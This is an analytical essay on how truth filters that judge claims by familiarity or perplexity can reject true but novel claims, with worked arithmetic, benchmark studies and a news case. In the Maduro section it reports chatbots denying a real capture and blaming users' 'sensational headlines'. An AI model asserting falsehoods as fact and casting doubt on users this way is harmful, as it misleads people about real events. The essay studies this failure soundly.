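# Do familiarity-based truth filters suppress correct but novel claims from capable models?

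## What a familiarity-based truth filter is and how it can reject true claims

A familiarity-based truth filter accepts a claim from an AI system, or rewards the system for making it, according to how close the claim is to an existing reference, which may be a body of text, a model's predictions, or the grader's beliefs. Engineers seldom use this name and instead speak of fact-checkers, hallucination detectors, consistency checks and judges. They build these tools because AI systems make things up, often in prose as fluent as their correct answers. Comparing an output with what people already know removes many fabrications with little effort. It can also remove a true statement that nobody has written down yet, and that loss grows as AI systems become better at finding such statements.

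Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Developers adjust the program's internal numbers until it predicts a very large collection of writing well. The program then produces new text by drawing one token after another from its own probabilities. The collection ends at a date called the training cutoff, so a model with a March cutoff has not been trained on the results of an April election. Developers usually then train the model further with rewards, which are numbers that score its outputs. This training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely, but nothing in the procedure requires the scores to reflect whether an output is true.

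A familiarity-based filter compares a claim with a body of text or accepted belief, called its reference corpus. A claim is novel if the reference corpus neither states it nor makes it likely. Discoveries and fabrications can both be novel, so familiarity alone does not distinguish them. When the filter rejects a true claim, the error is called a false rejection.

### Four measures of closeness

One way to measure closeness is to look for support in retrieved documents. A program splits an answer into single claims, fetches Wikipedia articles or web pages on the subject, and has a second model decide whether those documents support each claim. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) traces this procedure to FActScore, a 2023 method with two verdicts, supported and not supported. Saeed and Razniewski use three: supported, refuted, and insufficient evidence. They had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI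 model, write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and compared its claims with Wikipedia wherever Wikipedia covered the subject. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and refuted 1.2%. It had insufficient evidence to settle the other 30.5%, and nobody knows how many of those were true. A filter with only two verdicts would have rejected nearly a third of all the claims, though Wikipedia contradicted only about one in 26 of the rejected ones.

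Probability under a language model is another measure, and it needs no search. The usual unit is surprise per token. As Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, define it, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

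perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

so a perplexity of 6 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among six equally likely tokens.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, built a filter based on this measure. They took GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose training text predates the disease, trained it further on passages from scholarly articles, and computed the perplexity of 142 scientific claims about the virus. They counted a claim as false if its perplexity was above a threshold, which varied between 15 and 24 across splits of the data. The filter got 75.4% of the claims right and beat the four fact-checking models they compared it with. But 101 of the 142 claims were labeled false, so calling every claim false would have scored 71%.

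One of those 101 claims was "Sunlight actually can kill the novel COVID-19". Its perplexity was 385.0, more than twice the 178.2 of the false claim "5G helps COVID-19 spread", while the true claims that Lee and colleagues list range from 3.4 to 26.5. A year later Raiteux, Eschlimann and colleagues (2021), in *Inactivation of SARS-CoV-2 by Simulated Sunlight on Contaminated Surfaces*, dried the virus on steel at room temperature and shone artificial sunlight on it in a chamber at 35°C. The virus lost 90% of its infectivity every 9 minutes and 12 seconds under light comparable to cloudy weather, and every 2 minutes and 12 seconds under stronger light. The claim was therefore right about virus on surfaces, though the experiment doesn't support sunlight as a treatment for patients. One example can't establish an error rate, but it does show that perplexity responds to how rarely such words follow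 one another in the text the model has learned.

A third kind of filter looks at agreement among answers. The developer asks a model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. This tests each answer against the model's own expectations. It adds no outside knowledge, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out, and a model that is overconfident about a falsehood will repeat it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) notes that every sample inherits the same systematic errors, so a confidently wrong model's error becomes the majority answer. Polling several independently trained models did better in that paper's tests. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten model judges were wrong together and found that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.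 A correct answer that only one model in ten can find also loses a majority vote, even if the other nine are independent.

The last measure is agreement with an evaluator, a person or model that grades claims by what it already believes. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, an essay from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, imagines a model in 1543 called LatGPT, trained on vast amounts of church text. Asked about Copernicus, LatGPT answers that heliocentrism is false because it contradicts the Pope. The answer honestly reflects what the model has absorbed, but it is wrong. Real evaluators have milder forms of the problem. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that a model judge's own tendency to hallucinate affects its verdicts, and Nik Khah and Bahreini review studies in which model judges scored easily predicted text higher than human raters did. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency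 as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a similar tendency in people. In a 1977 experiment, participants heard forty statements, some true and some false, and later rated the ones they heard a second time as more likely to be true than new ones.

### Unfamiliar and false

All four measures group unfamiliar claims with false ones. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains why this is a mistake. A reference can support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. A benchmark could flag an answer if any claim in it lacks support, or only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual claim that is false. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference answer is "Canberra". The answer "Canberra, founded in 1913" fails the first criterion but passes the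 second, because the date is correct but missing from the reference.

A grader can reject many correct answers when it checks for support rather than contradiction. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness, then compared automatic graders with those labels. When told to grade 300 of the answers for support, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrongly flagged 110 correct answers and missed one incorrect one. When told to separate missing support from contradiction, it raised only 20 false alarms but missed 13 incorrect answers. An entailment checker, a program that tests whether one text follows from another, did worse, with false alarms making up 98% to 99% of its errors. Removing extra material from answers graded for support cut the false-alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%. Results also vary by grader, as Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model,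 raised only 27 false alarms when given the same instruction to grade the same 300 answers for support.

These answers contained ordinary facts missing from a very short reference, not discoveries, so the remedy looks easier here than it would be elsewhere. A judge can accept the founding date of Canberra because the date is in its training text. No existing text can settle a claim that is new to everyone, so a judge told to grade for truth can only rely on its expectations.

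A familiarity-based filter can also accept false claims. *DREAM* (2026) describes a test with 15 pairs of claims, one correct and one plausible but wrong, each with a citation that supported it. As the experimenters replaced more of the correct claims with wrong ones, the score from a citation-checking method did not change. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define familiarity as the likelihood that a model's training data included related claims, and their familiar statements include one that places the fictional city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean.

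### A thousand outputs

Some invented numbers illustrate a filter's benefits and drawbacks. Suppose a model produces 1,000 claims. Of these, 900 are familiar, and 855 of the familiar ones are true. The other 100 are novel, and only 10 of those are true. Without a filter, 865 of the claims are true, an accuracy of 86.5%.

If the filter passes only the familiar claims, accuracy among the claims that pass rises to 855 in 900, or 95%. The filter keeps 855 of the 865 true claims, or 98.8%. It rejects all 10 true novel claims, yet it would look very successful on ordinary metrics.

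Now suppose the developer improves the model so that 60 of its 100 novel claims are true, without changing the filter. Filtering still raises accuracy, from 91.5% to 95%, but it now discards 60 true claims to stop 40 false ones. The table varies only the number of true novel claims.

| True claims among the 100 novel ones | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter | Share of all true claims kept | True claims lost | False novel claims stopped |
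|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.5% | 95% | 98.8% | 10 | 90 |
| 50 | 90.5% | 95% | 94.5% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 91.5% | 95% | 93.4% | 60 | 40 |
| 95 | 95% | 95% | 90.0% | 95 | 5 |

The filter improves accuracy only if fewer than 95 of the 100 novel claims are true. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy of the novel and familiar claims, so removing the novel claims raises it only if they are less accurate than the familiar ones. If more than 95 are true, the filter lowers accuracy.

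But accuracy among passed claims leaves out the claims the filter rejects. If we count both false claims passed and true claims rejected, the filter stops helping much earlier, at 50 true novel claims. With 60, the filtered system makes 105 mistakes (45 familiar falsehoods passed and 60 truths rejected), while the unfiltered system makes 85. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a gain of 3.5 points and conclude that the filter was still helping.

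### When a verdict carries information

Could a looser filter fix this? That depends on which novel claims it lets through, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, says exactly how. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives the handiest form: the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a novel claim that a filter has passed, this becomes

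odds of truth after passing = odds of truth before × (share of true novel claims that pass ÷ share of false novel claims that pass)

In the first batch, the odds that a novel claim is true are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9, before filtering. Suppose the developer loosens the filter so that it passes a fifth of the novel claims, whether or not they are true. Two true claims and 18 false ones then pass, so the odds are still 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 1. The developer has recovered two true claims but can't tell which of the 20 they are.

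A check that passes 80% of true novel claims and 10% of false ones would have a ratio of 8. In the first batch, it would pass eight true claims and nine false ones, so a novel claim that passes would have a 47% chance of being true instead of 10%. In the second batch, which has 60 true novel claims, it would pass 48 true claims and four false ones, so a novel claim that passes would have a 92% chance of being true.

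A filter's overall figures can make it look like a fair detector of truth even if it can't tell true novel claims from false ones. Across all 1,000 outputs of the first batch, the original filter passes 98.8% of true claims and 33.3% of false ones, a ratio of about 3. This difference comes entirely from separating familiar claims from novel ones. The filter refuses every novel claim, so a refusal leaves the odds that a novel claim is true at 1 to 9.

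The test of a familiarity-based filter in any field is therefore whether it passes true novel claims more often than false novel claims, and by how much. That difference is its discrimination among novel claims, and a test set made up mostly of familiar claims will not reveal it.

Familiarity may still help separate true novel claims from false ones. Reber and Unkelbach, drawing on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, note that a true belief has to be consistent with other true beliefs, so a real discovery might on average be somewhat closer to accepted knowledge than a random invention is. But it might be further away if inventions imitate accepted knowledge and discoveries do not. Researchers would have to measure this in each field.

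### Why refusal is often reasonable

The case for filtering is strong when most novel claims are false. If only one novel claim in ten is true, a developer who refuses them all is right nine times out of ten, and refusal is the better policy unless rejecting a true claim does more than nine times as much harm as accepting a false one. For medical advice to the public, few people would say it does. Being able to refuse claims with little effort is also valuable where AI systems can write papers faster than referees can read them.

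Low odds are common in human research as well. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that a finding's chance of being true depends partly on the ratio of true relationships to absent ones among those its field tests. A field that tests many unlikely hypotheses will publish many errors even if its researchers are honest. Similarly, Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to show that in everyday judgment, ease of processing, the feeling that a statement is easy to take in, is a reliable cue to truth provided that most of the statements a person has met are true. People can also adjust how they use this cue. In one experiment Reber and Unkelbach review, participants who learned from examples that the easily read statements were false began to judge hard-to-read statements as more likely to be true.

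Both arguments depend on the share of true claims among a model's novel outputs, which varies by model. A developer who chose to reject novel claims when that share was 10% has a reason to reconsider when it reaches 60%. At 60%, rejecting them makes sense only if accepting a false claim is more than 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

Low odds are also a reason to look for better evidence. Pauker gives the likelihood ratio of a single unbiased study as its power (the chance that it detects a real effect) divided by its false-positive rate. With the conventional values of 80% and 5%, the ratio is 16, so a positive result raises a claim's probability of being true from 10% to 64%. Such a study is an independent check, meaning that its result does not depend on how much the claim resembles earlier text. A proof checker, which is a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument,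 is also an independent check.

### Rejected, delayed, never produced

Suppressing a true claim can mean three things. The filter may reject the claim permanently, or it may only delay it until the reference corpus covers it. The model may also never produce the claim.

The filter rejects or delays claims when the developer uses it as a gate, which acts on finished outputs and leaves the model unchanged. A rejected claim remains in a log, and anyone with a better test can return to it. The sunlight claim shows how a rejection can become a delay. A filter with access to the paper by Raiteux and colleagues could find support for the claim there in 2021, but not in 2020. The delay ended because people in a laboratory tested the question without asking whether the claim sounded likely. If every route to publication ran through the same filter, such support could not enter the corpus.

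The third kind of loss comes from using the filter as a training signal, meaning a reward or label that shapes the model's later output. Training can make output more familiar. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from raw model to finished assistant, and had each stage write short stories. When scored by a model from the other family, the trained versions' stories were less surprising per token, by 7.0% to 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. The same training barely changed how much the models favored predictable stories when judging them, so a model's output can become more predictable without much change in its judgments. This is evidence about the mechanism, but it leaves open whether discoveries disappear, because stories make no claims to truth and the training did not reward familiarity as such. The essay on truth-seeking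 describes a more direct route, in which training a model to imitate human answers penalizes it for raising considerations the humans missed. Its remedy was to reward the model for covering the considerations in the human answer, with no penalty for adding others.

Losses of this third kind are hard to count. Suppose training with a familiarity reward turns the model that produced the second batch into one that makes 1,000 familiar claims, 950 of them true. A gate placed after it would record no false rejections because it would receive no novel claims, and the 60 true novel claims would not appear in any log. To find them, a developer would have to train a second copy of the model without the familiarity reward and test its novel claims independently.

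## True news that models had not read: the capture of Nicolás Maduro

It took a year for a laboratory to test the claim about sunlight and the coronavirus. In January 2026, two AI services rejected the true claim that Nicolás Maduro had been captured, only hours after the president of the United States announced it.

At about 2 a.m. on January 3, US helicopters flew over Caracas amid explosions. A few hours later, President Trump posted that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him out of the country. Wired described the raid that day in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, which also reported the magazine's own test of chatbots. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and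 Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It also asked Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers.

When asked about Maduro's capture, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that no credible reporting or official records supported the question's premise. Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

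The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. No model could have trained on news a few hours old, so cutoffs can't explain why two services failed and two succeeded. A correct answer had to come from information fetched at the time of the question. When the Tow Center put Wired's question to ChatGPT on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

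### From an unfamiliar event to a denial

Searching the web uses computing power and slows the answer, so most chatbots don't do it for every question. Automated routing decides whether to search based on the question's wording and context, but the companies don't disclose how. On January 3, ChatGPT's routing probably classified a question about that morning's news as answerable from the training text. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that Perplexity's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used fewer resources on it. His explanation doesn't identify what triggered the flag. If the event's improbability did, a familiarity-based filter acted before the service had searched properly for evidence.

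Without a search, the model could use only its training text, in which Maduro was still president and nothing described his capture. The accurate answer would have been that it had no information after September 2024. ChatGPT instead treated the absence of a record as proof that the capture had not happened. Valjakka and colleagues found the same error in automatic graders, which confused missing support with contradiction.

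The question also assumed that the capture had happened, so denying it left open why the user believed it. In the passage that Marcus quotes, ChatGPT blamed "sensational headlines" and misinformation on social media, and suggested that people were confusing sanctions or criminal charges with military action. Perplexity also pointed to misinformation, although it stated that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", a date that was a good reason to search again. CJR warns that such answers may persuade users that somebody has manipulated them. It also argues that a company that advertises real-time search has sold a defective product if the search doesn't run on a plain question about current events.

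The suspicion had some basis, because false material about the raid was also spreading. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) used a watermark detector to trace some viral photographs of the capture to Google's AI tools. PolitiFact found inaccurate flags and disappearing objects in clips that supposedly showed Venezuelans celebrating. A filter that rejected every unfamiliar claim about the raid would have caught this false material but also rejected the true report that Maduro had been captured.

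At least two websites then repeated the error while summarizing Wired's article. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* says Wired tested the chatbots with a "fabricated scenario", and *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026) calls the raid a "fictional crisis". A search tool could now retrieve either page as evidence that the capture never happened.

### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

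One incident can't show how often models reject true news. Several research groups have looked for a general effect by comparing how well models fact-check claims from before and after the models' training cutoffs, and their results conflict.

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already rated. They asked five models to label each claim true or false, or to give no verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72.6% on claims from before its cutoff to 80.5% on later ones, even though models should do worse on events they have never read about. GPT-3.5 improved more, from 66.1% to 79.8%. GPT-4o also declined to give a verdict on 43% of the claims. In a follow-up with 1,970 claims about events after the cutoff, it gave a verdict on only 917 and was right on 83.5% of those.

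Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *RealFactBench*. All seven language models they compared did worse on claims from 2025 than on claims from before 2024. GPT-4o's score fell from 70.1 to 48.7, and its share of "unknown" answers rose from 7.5% to 29%.

The two groups used different scores, which may explain much of their disagreement. Saju and colleagues reported accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right. Yang and colleagues reported macro F1, which averages a model's separate scores on the "true" and "false" labels, so each label counts equally even if one is rare. A model that labels everything false gets zero for the "true" label and can't score above 50. Yang and colleagues also measured the correlation between verdicts and the truth, where 0 means guessing. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.405 to −0.022, so its verdicts on the later claims were no better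 than chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation fell less, from 0.471 to 0.291.

Accuracy can hide such a collapse because fact-checkers mostly examine claims they suspect are false. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected fact-checked claims through the ClaimReview project for *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, and more than 75% were rated false or misleading. Saju and colleagues also took their newer claims from ClaimReview. On claims with that mix of ratings, a model that always answered "false" would be right more than 75% of the time.

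The arithmetic is simple:

accuracy = (share of claims that are false × share of false claims rejected) + (share of claims that are true × share of true claims accepted)

Suppose a filter rejects 95% of true recent claims and 95% of false ones. Its accuracy is 59% on a test where 60% of the claims are false (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05), and 86% on a test where 90% are false. Accuracy is higher on the second test only because more of its claims are false, since the filter rejects true and false claims at the same rate in both.

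Something like this may have happened in the comparison by Saju and colleagues. Their claims up to 2020 came from an older dataset and the later ones from ClaimReview, so the share of false claims may have changed along with the dates. Their before-and-after figures combine true and false claims, so they can't show whether this happened. Saju and colleagues offer other explanations: OpenAI may have updated its models after the official cutoff, some late claims concern earlier events, and the models may react to a claim's style rather than its content.

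### Eight true claims among 196

Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, tested their fact-checking system on 196 claims published on or after December 6, 2024, the release date of Llama 3.3, the language model the system uses. The test set was unbalanced, with 182 false claims, eight true ones and six unverifiable ones. The system labeled 178 claims correctly, four fewer than it would have by labeling every claim false.

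| | Fact-checking system | Always "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| True claims accepted | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Other claims wrongly labeled true | 12 | 0 |
| Macro F1 (out of 1) | 0.69 | 0.32 |

The program that rejects everything is more accurate than the system, but it would have rejected every true report in the set, while the system found most of them. The system labeled 18 claims true, and six of them were. A claim it labeled true therefore had a 33% chance of being true, compared with 4% for claims in the set overall. The system accepted 75% of the true claims and less than 7% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio above 11. That ratio is a rough estimate because the set had only eight true claims, and the 95% confidence interval for the 75% acceptance rate runs from about 35% to 97%.

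The system sent each claim to Google AI Mode, which searches the web and summarizes the results, so it did not have to judge the claims by familiarity. It asked for dated evidence from the time of the claim up to the present. In one example that Eldifrawi and colleagues print, about a British politician's statement on living standards, the evidence included an article on that statement by the fact-checking organization Full Fact. The system could therefore sometimes read a verdict that a person had already published. Its six successes show that search can find true news, but they are little evidence of how well a model recognizes true news unaided.

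A better test of whether an unaided model can judge novel claims is to compare its ratings of true and false claims about the same recent events, without search. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 40 true claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff and 240 false ones written by GPT-4o. The model rated how believable each claim was on a scale from 1 to 7 while role-playing various American adults. The true claims averaged 4.03 and the false ones 3.25. Given a random true claim and a random false one, the model ranks the true one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So an unaided model can distinguish true novel claims from false ones somewhat better than chance. Some of this may come from differences in style between GPT-4o's inventions and the true claims, which were compiled from news outlets and official sources. On false claims for which the model reported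 no factual basis, the gap between true and false shrank from 0.78 to 0.28 points.

Guo and colleagues then briefed the model on persuasion techniques common in misinformation and reminded it that a persuasive style does not make a claim false, and the 68% rose to 81%. The reminder mattered for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 when told only about the techniques, but did not lower its rating of false ones. Making a model more suspicious can therefore lead it to reject more true claims without catching more false ones.

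### Six chatbots and 2,100 news questions

Letting a model search the web helps much more than improving how it judges claims from memory. When Yang and colleagues let GPT-4o search for the claims it had got wrong, it corrected 53% of them, and the Chinese model Moonshot-V1 corrected 60%. To save money they retested only the errors, so they could not measure how often search would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

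Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six complete chatbot systems with search switched on. Each day for 14 days in February 2026, they turned that day's BBC reports in six languages into 150 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 2,100. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. On the questions about the United States and Canada, accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. In a one-day comparison, the chatbots scored 16 to 17 points lower when they had to answer in their own words.

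More than 70% of the errors came from retrieval, when the chatbot either found nothing relevant or relied on a source about the same topic with different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, gives another example of familiarity leading to an error. BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. One chatbot instead found an English-language industry site with the widely circulated figure of 10–12%, and answered 10%.

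Another 8.2% of the errors occurred because the model overrode evidence it had retrieved with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. Here a familiarity-based filter operated even after a successful search, but only in 123 of the 12,600 answers, or about 1%. The audit can't show how often chatbots deny events outright, as ChatGPT did in January, because its questions supplied the date and asked for a detail of the news, not whether the event had happened.

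A developer might try to prevent such denials by making chatbots trust their users more. Suzgun and colleagues tested the opposite risk, that chatbots accept false claims, by altering one fact in each question, such as crediting a figure to the wrong organization. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 19%. Grok 4 noticed only 59% of the false premises but kept the highest accuracy, 70%, because its searches often led to the right facts anyway. These figures are approximate, with only 100 altered questions per model, but they suggest that it is better to have a model look for evidence than to adjust how much it trusts users.

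### When there is no page to find

ChatGPT could correct itself by January 5 because officials and journalists had reported the capture online. Officials knew of the raid because their own government had carried it out, and journalists could question them and people in Caracas, so neither group needed an earlier web page.

Unlike the news a chatbot user asks about, a new result from a scientist or an AI system has no page supporting it on the first day. A search returns either nothing or the view that the result would overturn. A search for a made-up result would return the same, so a filter that requires a supporting page will reject both.

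## Probability as a test of truth in scientific text

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a filter can score a new scientific result even when no page about it exists. Lee and colleagues used this to reject coronavirus claims whose perplexity was above a threshold. Other researchers have since applied perplexity to neuroscience results and to the abstracts of more than two million papers. How well perplexity works depends largely on whether researchers use it to choose between two versions of a text or to reject every text above a fixed threshold.

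### How surprise adds up over a text

Researchers usually compute perplexity with logarithms, because the product of several hundred small probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately. For a text X of t tokens, the formula is

PPL(X) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to token i after reading all the tokens before it. This gives the same number as the earlier formula with the product.

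A text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has an average log probability of −1.04, so its perplexity is e^1.04, or 2.8. If the last token instead has a probability of 0.001, the average falls to −2.42 and the perplexity rises to 11.2.

One unexpected word can quadruple the perplexity of a very short text, but it hardly changes that of an abstract. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) gives an example from materials science. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, gave the first token of the word "distortions" a probability of about two in a million. One such token would raise the perplexity of a 250-token abstract from 9 to only about 9.4. The rest of the perplexity comes from the abstract's ordinary vocabulary and phrasing. The unexpected word was also part of a method's name, so its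 low probability had no bearing on whether the method works.

### Choosing between two texts and setting a cutoff

A developer can use perplexity as a filter in two ways. They can compare two versions of a text and accept the one with the lower perplexity, or they can accept any text whose perplexity is below a cutoff c.

Two versions of one abstract share a topic, a style and a description of methods. Every token before the first altered word has the same probability in both, so the difference in total log probability comes from the altered words and how well the later text fits them. A filter with a probability cutoff scores each text alone, so vocabulary and style also affect the result. A sound result in a field with rare terms can therefore get a lower probability than a false result in plain prose.

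Linguists have a similar problem when they use probability to judge grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. A grammatical sentence about a strange event can be less probable than an ungrammatical one about a common event, so no probability threshold separates the two kinds of sentence. But if two sentences carry nearly the same message, most of the difference in their probabilities should come from grammar.

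### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can tell a published abstract from an altered version of it. Its benchmark, BrainBench, uses abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the results in each abstract but left the background and methods alone. They might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases", with matching changes later in the abstract to keep it coherent. This produced 200 pairs of abstracts.

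The experimenters computed each model's perplexity for both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. They also recruited 202 neuroscientists and analyzed the answers of the 171 who passed their quality checks. These neuroscientists had an average of ten years' experience, and each judged nine pairs, including some that GPT-4 had written. On average, the 15 models picked the published version 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on a pair raised human accuracy to 66.2%.

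The models' rule passed 81.4% of the published results and 18.6% of the altered ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.4. If the two versions were equally likely to be real before the choice, the odds that the chosen one is real are 4.4 to 1. The neuroscientists' ratio is 1.7. A model can therefore use closeness to learned patterns to pick out real results it has not read.

The models relied on the whole abstract to do this. They did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing an altered result, and they also did worse when the experimenters mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. A bare claim, such as the one about sunlight and the coronavirus, lacks the description of methods that helped them here. The models were also right more often when the gap in perplexity was larger.

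### Had the models already read the results?

A published abstract might have low perplexity only because the model memorized it during training. Luo and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including comparing a text's perplexity with how much zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but has low perplexity has probably been memorized. The BrainBench abstracts did not show this pattern, unlike the Gettysburg Address. However, this check is weak for scientific papers, because papers known to be in some models' training data looked much like papers known to be absent from it.

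The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on those from later in the year, although the early ones were more likely to have been online as drafts before training ended. In the most convincing check, the experimenters trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022, which could not include the 2023 abstracts. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the neuroscientists, and the largest, with 774 million, scored 72%. These models are far smaller than most of the 15 in the main test, so their lower scores don't suggest that the others had seen the answers.

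In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience literature with its characters in reverse order. These models had higher perplexity on the BrainBench abstracts than models trained on normal text, yet they picked the published version at least as often. The experiment had only three model sizes for each direction, so it could have missed a small difference in accuracy. Still, a perplexity cutoff tuned on the normal models would reject more abstracts when applied to the reversed ones, even though both kinds recognize the real result about equally well.

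### The results that the rule gets wrong

Choosing the version with lower perplexity fails whenever the published result is more surprising than the altered one. For the average model, this happened in about 37 of the 200 pairs. In some of those pairs, the two versions may have had nearly equal perplexity, and in others the published finding may have gone against what earlier papers suggested.

This limits what BrainBench can show about novel claims. The checks found no sign that earlier text had stated the BrainBench results, but the models chose correctly because patterns in that text made most of the results more likely than the alternatives. The fully novel results, which earlier text had not made likely, are probably concentrated among the models' errors. In the BrainBench paper, Luo and colleagues similarly worry that scientists may drop studies when a model's prediction differs from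 their own. That would sometimes be sensible, but the prediction could also reflect an error or gap in the literature, and the abandoned study could have been a breakthrough.

The test also supplies a second version of every result and guarantees that exactly one of the two was published. An AI system's discovery has no second version to compare it with. A developer could write the opposite of a claim that a drug increases some measurement, but it is harder to say what the opposite of a new mechanism would be. Even for the drug claim, both versions might be false, because the drug might have no effect.

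BrainBench treats the published result as the correct answer, but some published findings are wrong, as Ioannidis argued. A model that had learned which results tend to get published would score well even where those results are wrong. Until someone repeats the experiments, the same caution applies to newer models that forecast laboratory outcomes.

### Impossible sentences that sound familiar

The two versions of a BrainBench abstract use nearly the same words, so neither version's vocabulary fits the topic much better than the other's. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when one sentence's vocabulary does fit better.

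Their English sentences come in sets of five that differ in one word. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends as follows:

- "doctor" describes a typical event.
- "patient" describes an unusual but possible event, with a word related to the topic.
- "guest" also describes an unusual but possible event, but the word has little to do with cures or diseases.
- "medication" is related to the topic but makes the sentence impossible, because a medication can't discover anything.
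- "stamp" is both impossible and unrelated.

Each comparison used 154 pairs of English sentences, and a Mandarin version used 57. Michaelov and colleagues report testing 35 models, though their table of English scores lists 40. None of the models had the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. A model got a pair right if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. The table shows the range of English scores across the models.

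| Possible ending | Impossible ending | How often models favored the possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% |

Models almost always favored a typical event over an impossible one with an unrelated word. But every model did worse than chance when the possible event was unusual and had an unrelated word, while the impossible one had a related word. Scores on the Mandarin version of this comparison ranged from 22% to 50%.

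If a model gives the possible sentence the higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs, higher probability is evidence that a sentence is impossible. Llama-3-8B gave the possible sentence the higher probability in 31% of the "guest" and "medication" pairs. The rule therefore passed 31% of the possible sentences and 69% of the impossible ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.45, which is worse than choosing at random.

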